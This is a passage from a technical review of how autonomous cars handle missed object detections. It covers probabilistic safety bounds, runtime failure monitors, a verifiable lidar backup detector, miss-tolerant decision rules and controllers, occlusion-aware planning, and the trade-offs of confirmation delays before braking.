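Enlarging the boxes also leaves the planner less room. With these factors, a box covers 2.28 times its original area, so the planner may stop more often. A box that fitted a pedestrian perfectly would have an overlap score of 0.44 after enlargement. A test that requires 0.5 would count it as a miss, although it is safe for a planner that stays out of every box.

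### What a tighter bound costs

A bound on collisions is useful only if it is low enough to support a decision, and overestimates multiply from step to step. If the worst-case miss rate is twice the true rate at each step, the bound on missing an object in ten independent chances to detect it is 1,024 times too high. More data narrow the confidence intervals, and smaller bins reduce the widening from binning, but neither accounts for a cause of misses that persists across steps. The bound can therefore be much too high for ordinary misses but still much too low for a car that the detector never finds.

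Recording only which outputs are possible, not their rates, would avoid the second problem. Scarbro and Mangal compared that approach with their intervals in four case studies, none of which involved road driving. They found that models without rates can be too cautious to be usable, while models with single estimated rates were too optimistic. The intervals were most useful between these extremes. But the version with a full guarantee was practical only for the smaller models, and the faster version relies on sampling and has no such guarantee.

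A bound can also stop holding when conditions change. The rates from the CARLA runs apply only to the cars, weather and light in those runs. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how well an interval model fits a new environment. They build the model from recordings in one environment and calculate a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. They then use recordings from the new environment to calculate the probability that the true transition rates there lie within the model's intervals.

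The resulting guarantee has two parts, for example 90% confidence that the model still applies and, if it does, at least a 99% probability that a run is safe. If the new environment differs greatly from the old one, the confidence falls while the safety probability stays the same, so engineers can tell a dangerous system from an outdated model. Peper and colleagues tested this on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a simple simulated car climbing a hill. Their system model draws the environment's random influences afresh at every time step, so it also leaves out any cause that lasts for a whole approach.

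## How can the chain be interrupted while the car is driving?

A planner can't react to an object that is missing from its list, so a safeguard needs information from outside that list. It can use the detector's internal signals, the weather, a second detector or memory, or it can treat unseen space with caution. All of these methods raise false alarms, which cause needless braking.

### Spotting a likely miss at the detector

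Lowering the confidence threshold is the simplest response to missed detections, but it doesn't work well when the weather changes. In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019), a traffic-sign detector with a fixed threshold missed 25% of signs in normal images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Bringing the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every box the network proposed.

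A second network, trained on the detector's internal activations, can flag signs the detector missed. A missed sign often still causes strong activations at its position in the image. The second network examines strongly activated regions where the detector reported nothing, and separates missed signs from irrelevant patterns. At a setting that caught 80% of missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct on normal images and 76.5% in fog. The 80% covers only signs that left a strongly activated region, so the share it caught of all missed signs is probably lower.

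*TRIM* (2026) applies the idea to lidar and tracks activations over several frames to find signs of a current or upcoming miss that a single frame would not show. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor also uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. The paper criticises earlier monitors for relying only on the detector's own signals. Those signals can fail together with the detector, as they did when Xiong and colleagues tried to use UniAD's internal tokens to predict its collisions with missed objects.

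A monitor can also predict misses from the driving conditions, without using the detector's output. Salvi and colleagues ran their camera detector on 6,127 images and recorded the weather, scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and whether the detector had missed anything. A learning algorithm sorted the images into ten groups of similar conditions and gave each group a readable rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something in conditions like those. The rules predicted misses for two groups, one of dark images of city streets on clear nights and the other of certain images of city streets on overcast days. Engineers can bar the car from driving itself in those conditions and use the rules as a live warning in all others.

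The rules were almost useless as a live warning. The table shows results for the permitted conditions, calculated from the published scores. A dangerous miss here means a missed car directly ahead.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Frames with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The test contained only about 11 dangerous misses, so the percentages are rough. The fuzzy rules raised few needless alarms because they raised few alarms at all, and they caught only about 4% of all misses. The detector still missed something in about 40% of frames from the conditions where it already works reliably, although Salvi and colleagues argue that little remained to be gained there.

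*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The paper puts the true rate at no more than 3.6%, or about one scenario in 28, with 95% confidence. The monitor missed two failures in which the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper attributes this to a gap in the monitor's specification.

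### Checking the plan against the missing object

Most missed objects are harmless, so a car that braked at every alarm would be hard to use. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a network called SPARQ to pick out the alarms that matter:

1. A separate monitor reports that an object is probably missing, with an estimated position and velocity.
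2. SPARQ takes this report, the perceived scene, the map and the planned path, and rates the path as safe, risky or critical, as though the object were there.
3. If the planned path is unsafe, SPARQ rates alternatives and returns a better one. It can rate about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds, or 42 times a second.

In one example, SPARQ returned a path that changed lanes to avoid the missed car. In another, a curb and a neighbouring car left no safe option, and SPARQ returned a risky path that went off the road to pass the missed car.

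Chakraborty and colleagues trained SPARQ on nuPlan recordings. They removed road users from the recordings, generated paths without them, and then used a slower rule-based program to score those paths with the road users put back. On unseen recordings, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%.

Those rates apply to each check, so the share of alarms that are real depends on how often paths are dangerous. If one in every 1,000 checked paths is dangerous, SPARQ catches it about 92% of the time but also raises 81 false alarms per 1,000 checks. Only about one alarm in 90 would be real, so SPARQ needs a monitor in front of it that rarely raises false alarms.

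Worst-case methods raise more false alarms. They calculate everywhere the missed car could go and reject any path that crosses that region. The most cautious one in the comparison caught 99% of critical paths, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. SPARQ caught 92%, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The comparison favours SPARQ, because SPARQ had learned to imitate the program that supplied the correct answers.

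The larger weakness is that Chakraborty and colleagues assume the first step. When they removed a road user from a recording, they gave SPARQ that road user's exact state. A real monitor may report only that something is probably wrong. Rahman and colleagues' method also marks a place in the image, but it doesn't give distance or speed.

### A second detector that engineers can verify

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs a second, much simpler detector on the lidar points, which avoids having to guess where the missing object is. The detector has no neural network and doesn't classify objects. It follows each column of laser points up from the ground and treats a point as part of an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees.

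Since this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues can prove how tall an obstacle must be for a given lidar to find it at a given distance. A straight line gives a usable bound, with constants a and b that depend on the lidar:

the detector finds the obstacle if height ≥ a × distance + b

A safety layer checks whether the main detector's list covers each obstacle that the simple detector finds. If it doesn't, and the obstacle and the car could reach the same place before the car can stop, the layer brakes. This guarantees that the car avoids a stationary obstacle as long as its speed stays below a limit, which is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed:

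safe speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking rate, L the delay and D the distance available for stopping. For a simulated lidar and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, roughly the height of a sedan's rear, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed D is about 21 metres, although the lidar's range is 100 metres, because farther away the gaps between beams are too wide to guarantee enough points on such a low obstacle.

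The calculation assumes braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety layer's worst-case computing times add up to about 0.05 seconds. With braking at 6 m/s² and the 0.3-second delay that Kaul and colleagues assume, the limit falls to about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with Apollo as the main system. When they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections, outcomes below the speed limit matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, but there were more collisions above the limit.

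The researchers also tested the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 obstacles on a possible collision course. An automatic check matched 7,402 of them to detections. The researchers inspected the remaining 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle split into two boxes, and concluded that the detector had missed none. An independent reviewer might have judged a few of the 163 differently.

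The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not crossing or oncoming traffic.
- It shrinks in bad weather. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold, which would lower the limit to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts it a hundredfold, to 1 metre. The lowest beam first meets the ground at 3.9 metres, and the method needs a ground point in front of the obstacle, so in dense fog there is no guarantee at all.
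- The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out noise.
- The layer brakes only for obstacles that the main detector has missed. If the main detector finds a deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer.

The last gap matters for two cases described earlier. Uber's software had the pedestrian in Tempe on its list but misjudged where she was going, so this safety layer would probably not have braked for her. It also would not help when an end-to-end model detects a car and still drives into it.

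*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a fallback path that groups sensor points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The last-resort brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* also works alongside the main system. In simulations where a lead car braked, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, all of them slow approaches to a stopped car. It did much worse with crossing traffic, partly because it is reserved for sudden intrusions, while the main system is expected to handle crossing vehicles that stay visible for several scans. A crossing car that the main detector misses for a whole second therefore gets less protection from the backup than one that appears suddenly.

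### Rules and controllers that allow for misses

Engineers can also leave perception as it is and change the rules that use it. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, show that two rules can agree whenever perception is perfect and still differ greatly when it isn't. In their example, the road ahead consists of 15 grid cells, and any relevant obstacle fills six of them. The detector correctly reports 85% of occupied cells and wrongly reports 20% of free ones as occupied. The table shows what happens as the rule requires more cells to be reported as occupied. The middle column is calculated from their formulas.

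| Cells that must report an obstacle | Obstacle present, rule overlooks it | Road clear, rule reports an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 6.1% |

How many reports of an object the car should require depends on the decision. Before overtaking, the danger is missing an oncoming car, so the car should require few reports when it checks the other lane. It can require more when it checks whether it needs to overtake at all. Fränzle and Hein propose a program that searches for the rule that allows a manoeuvre most often while keeping dangerous errors below a set limit, but they have not yet run experiments.

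The figures assume that each cell fails independently, but a neural detector tends to miss a whole car at once. If it misses 1% of obstacles completely, their cells behave like free ones, and the rule that needs three reports overlooks about 0.5% of obstacles, five times as many as in the table. Fränzle and Hein expect such dependencies in practice and leave them to later work.

The cruise controller of Yan and colleagues, the only one of four that stayed stable with frequent misses, has two settings. It switches between them depending on whether the detector currently finds the car ahead:

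detected: acceleration = −2.61 × distance error − 1.76 × speed error

missed: acceleration = −2.52 × speed error

The distance error is how much too close the ego vehicle is to the car ahead, and the speed error is how much faster it is moving than that car. If the ego vehicle is 2 metres too close and 1 m/s faster, it brakes at 7 m/s² while it detects the car and at 2.5 m/s² during a miss.

The design assumes that an estimate of the speed difference is still available during the miss, as it is when a tracker coasts. If the tracker has deleted the track, the second formula has no input. Yan and colleagues prove that the average squared error stays bounded, but an individual run can still end in a collision. The design also requires knowing in advance how often misses begin and end, which they concede varies with weather, traffic and light.

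### Planning for hidden areas

Some planners treat every place the sensors can't see as possibly occupied. Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, adapts a method that also remembers what it has seen:

1. Mark all road outside the field of view as possibly containing a vehicle.
2. At the next step, extend the marked area by the distance that hidden vehicles could have driven in the meantime.
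3. Remove whatever part of the marked area is now in view.
4. Choose only paths that avoid the marked area and everywhere its vehicles could go, and that end with the car stopped outside the intersection.

This doesn't protect against an object missed in plain view. As described in the third step, the planner treats visible space as free because it assumes the detector would have reported anything there. If the planner calculates its field of view from the detected objects, a missed car blocks none of that view, and the planner treats the car's position as free.

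Theunisse reduces this problem by calculating the field of view from raw lidar distances. When a laser beam hits an unrecognised car, the visible area ends there, so the system keeps treating the car's position as possibly occupied. A car that returns no laser points would still count as free space.

The drawback is that the car has to wait. Theunisse drove a small wheeled robot through a model intersection and measured the smallest gap between two vehicles that it would cross through.

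| | No allowance for sensor and control errors | With allowance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier views | 3.9 m | 6.7 m |
| With memory | 2.7 m | 4.7 m |

The other vehicles drove at up to 0.48 m/s, so the robot with both memory and error allowances needed a gap of about 10 seconds. When a parked vehicle blocked its view, it failed to cross in four of five set-ups, while the version without error allowances crossed every time. The allowances shrink the area that the robot counts as visible, and this caused more of the extra caution than the allowances for other errors did.

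### Braking at once or waiting for confirmation

A car that brakes on a single detection reacts fastest but also brakes for every brief phantom. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. If the reduction applied equally to the highway runs, the share of them with false braking would fall from 41.8% to about 15%. The rule filters out brief phantoms, which most of these were, but it would not filter out the 19-second one that Kaul and colleagues found.

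At ten frames per second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. If it had just enough room to stop by braking at 6 m/s² from the first detection, braking from the third means it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

The delay grows when the detector misses the object in some frames. If it has an independent 70% chance of finding the object in each frame, the first detection takes 1.4 frames on average, but three in a row take 6.4. The extra frames add half a second, or 10 metres at 20 m/s. The persistence rule therefore adds the most delay when the detector is weakest. Ganiuly and colleagues don't report how the rule alone affected collisions, which is needed to compare it with braking at once. Uber's one-second suppression had the same purpose but a longer wait.

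Their other safeguards address missed detections more directly. When detections become unstable, a cautious fallback slows the car. In highway following with a disappearing lead car, this fallback cut collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and lengthened travel time by 6.8%. Another safeguard limits how fast the braking command can change. In 78.5% of the affected runs, it stopped the car from alternately braking and accelerating. Such a limit can also do harm, as Uber's did in Tempe.

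With all three safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. The persistence rule alone reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%, so the other two safeguards may have added some needless braking, although the figures may cover different runs.

These results support slowing down early when detections are unstable, and requiring confirmation from later frames only while the car has distance to spare. If an obstacle is first detected far ahead, the car can wait two more frames and still brake in time. But a fixed three-frame rule requires the same wait even when the car is at the last point where braking would help.

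### Tests on real vehicles

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation or recordings. Chakraborty et al., Salvi et al. and Rahman et al. used recorded data, Bansal et al. used recordings and simulation, and Yan et al. and Ganiuly et al. used only simulation.

Planning for hidden areas has advanced further, to tests on physical vehicles. Theunisse's robots drove on lanes half a metre wide. The thesis also cites an earlier planner of the same type that accounts for hidden pedestrians and cyclists, which researchers tested on a real car. Hayat and colleagues developed their gap-remembering cruise controller for a car that they tested in real traffic.

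The closest real example of an independent second system is the factory emergency brake that Uber switched off in its Volvos. Thatcham Research tested the brake on a closed course.
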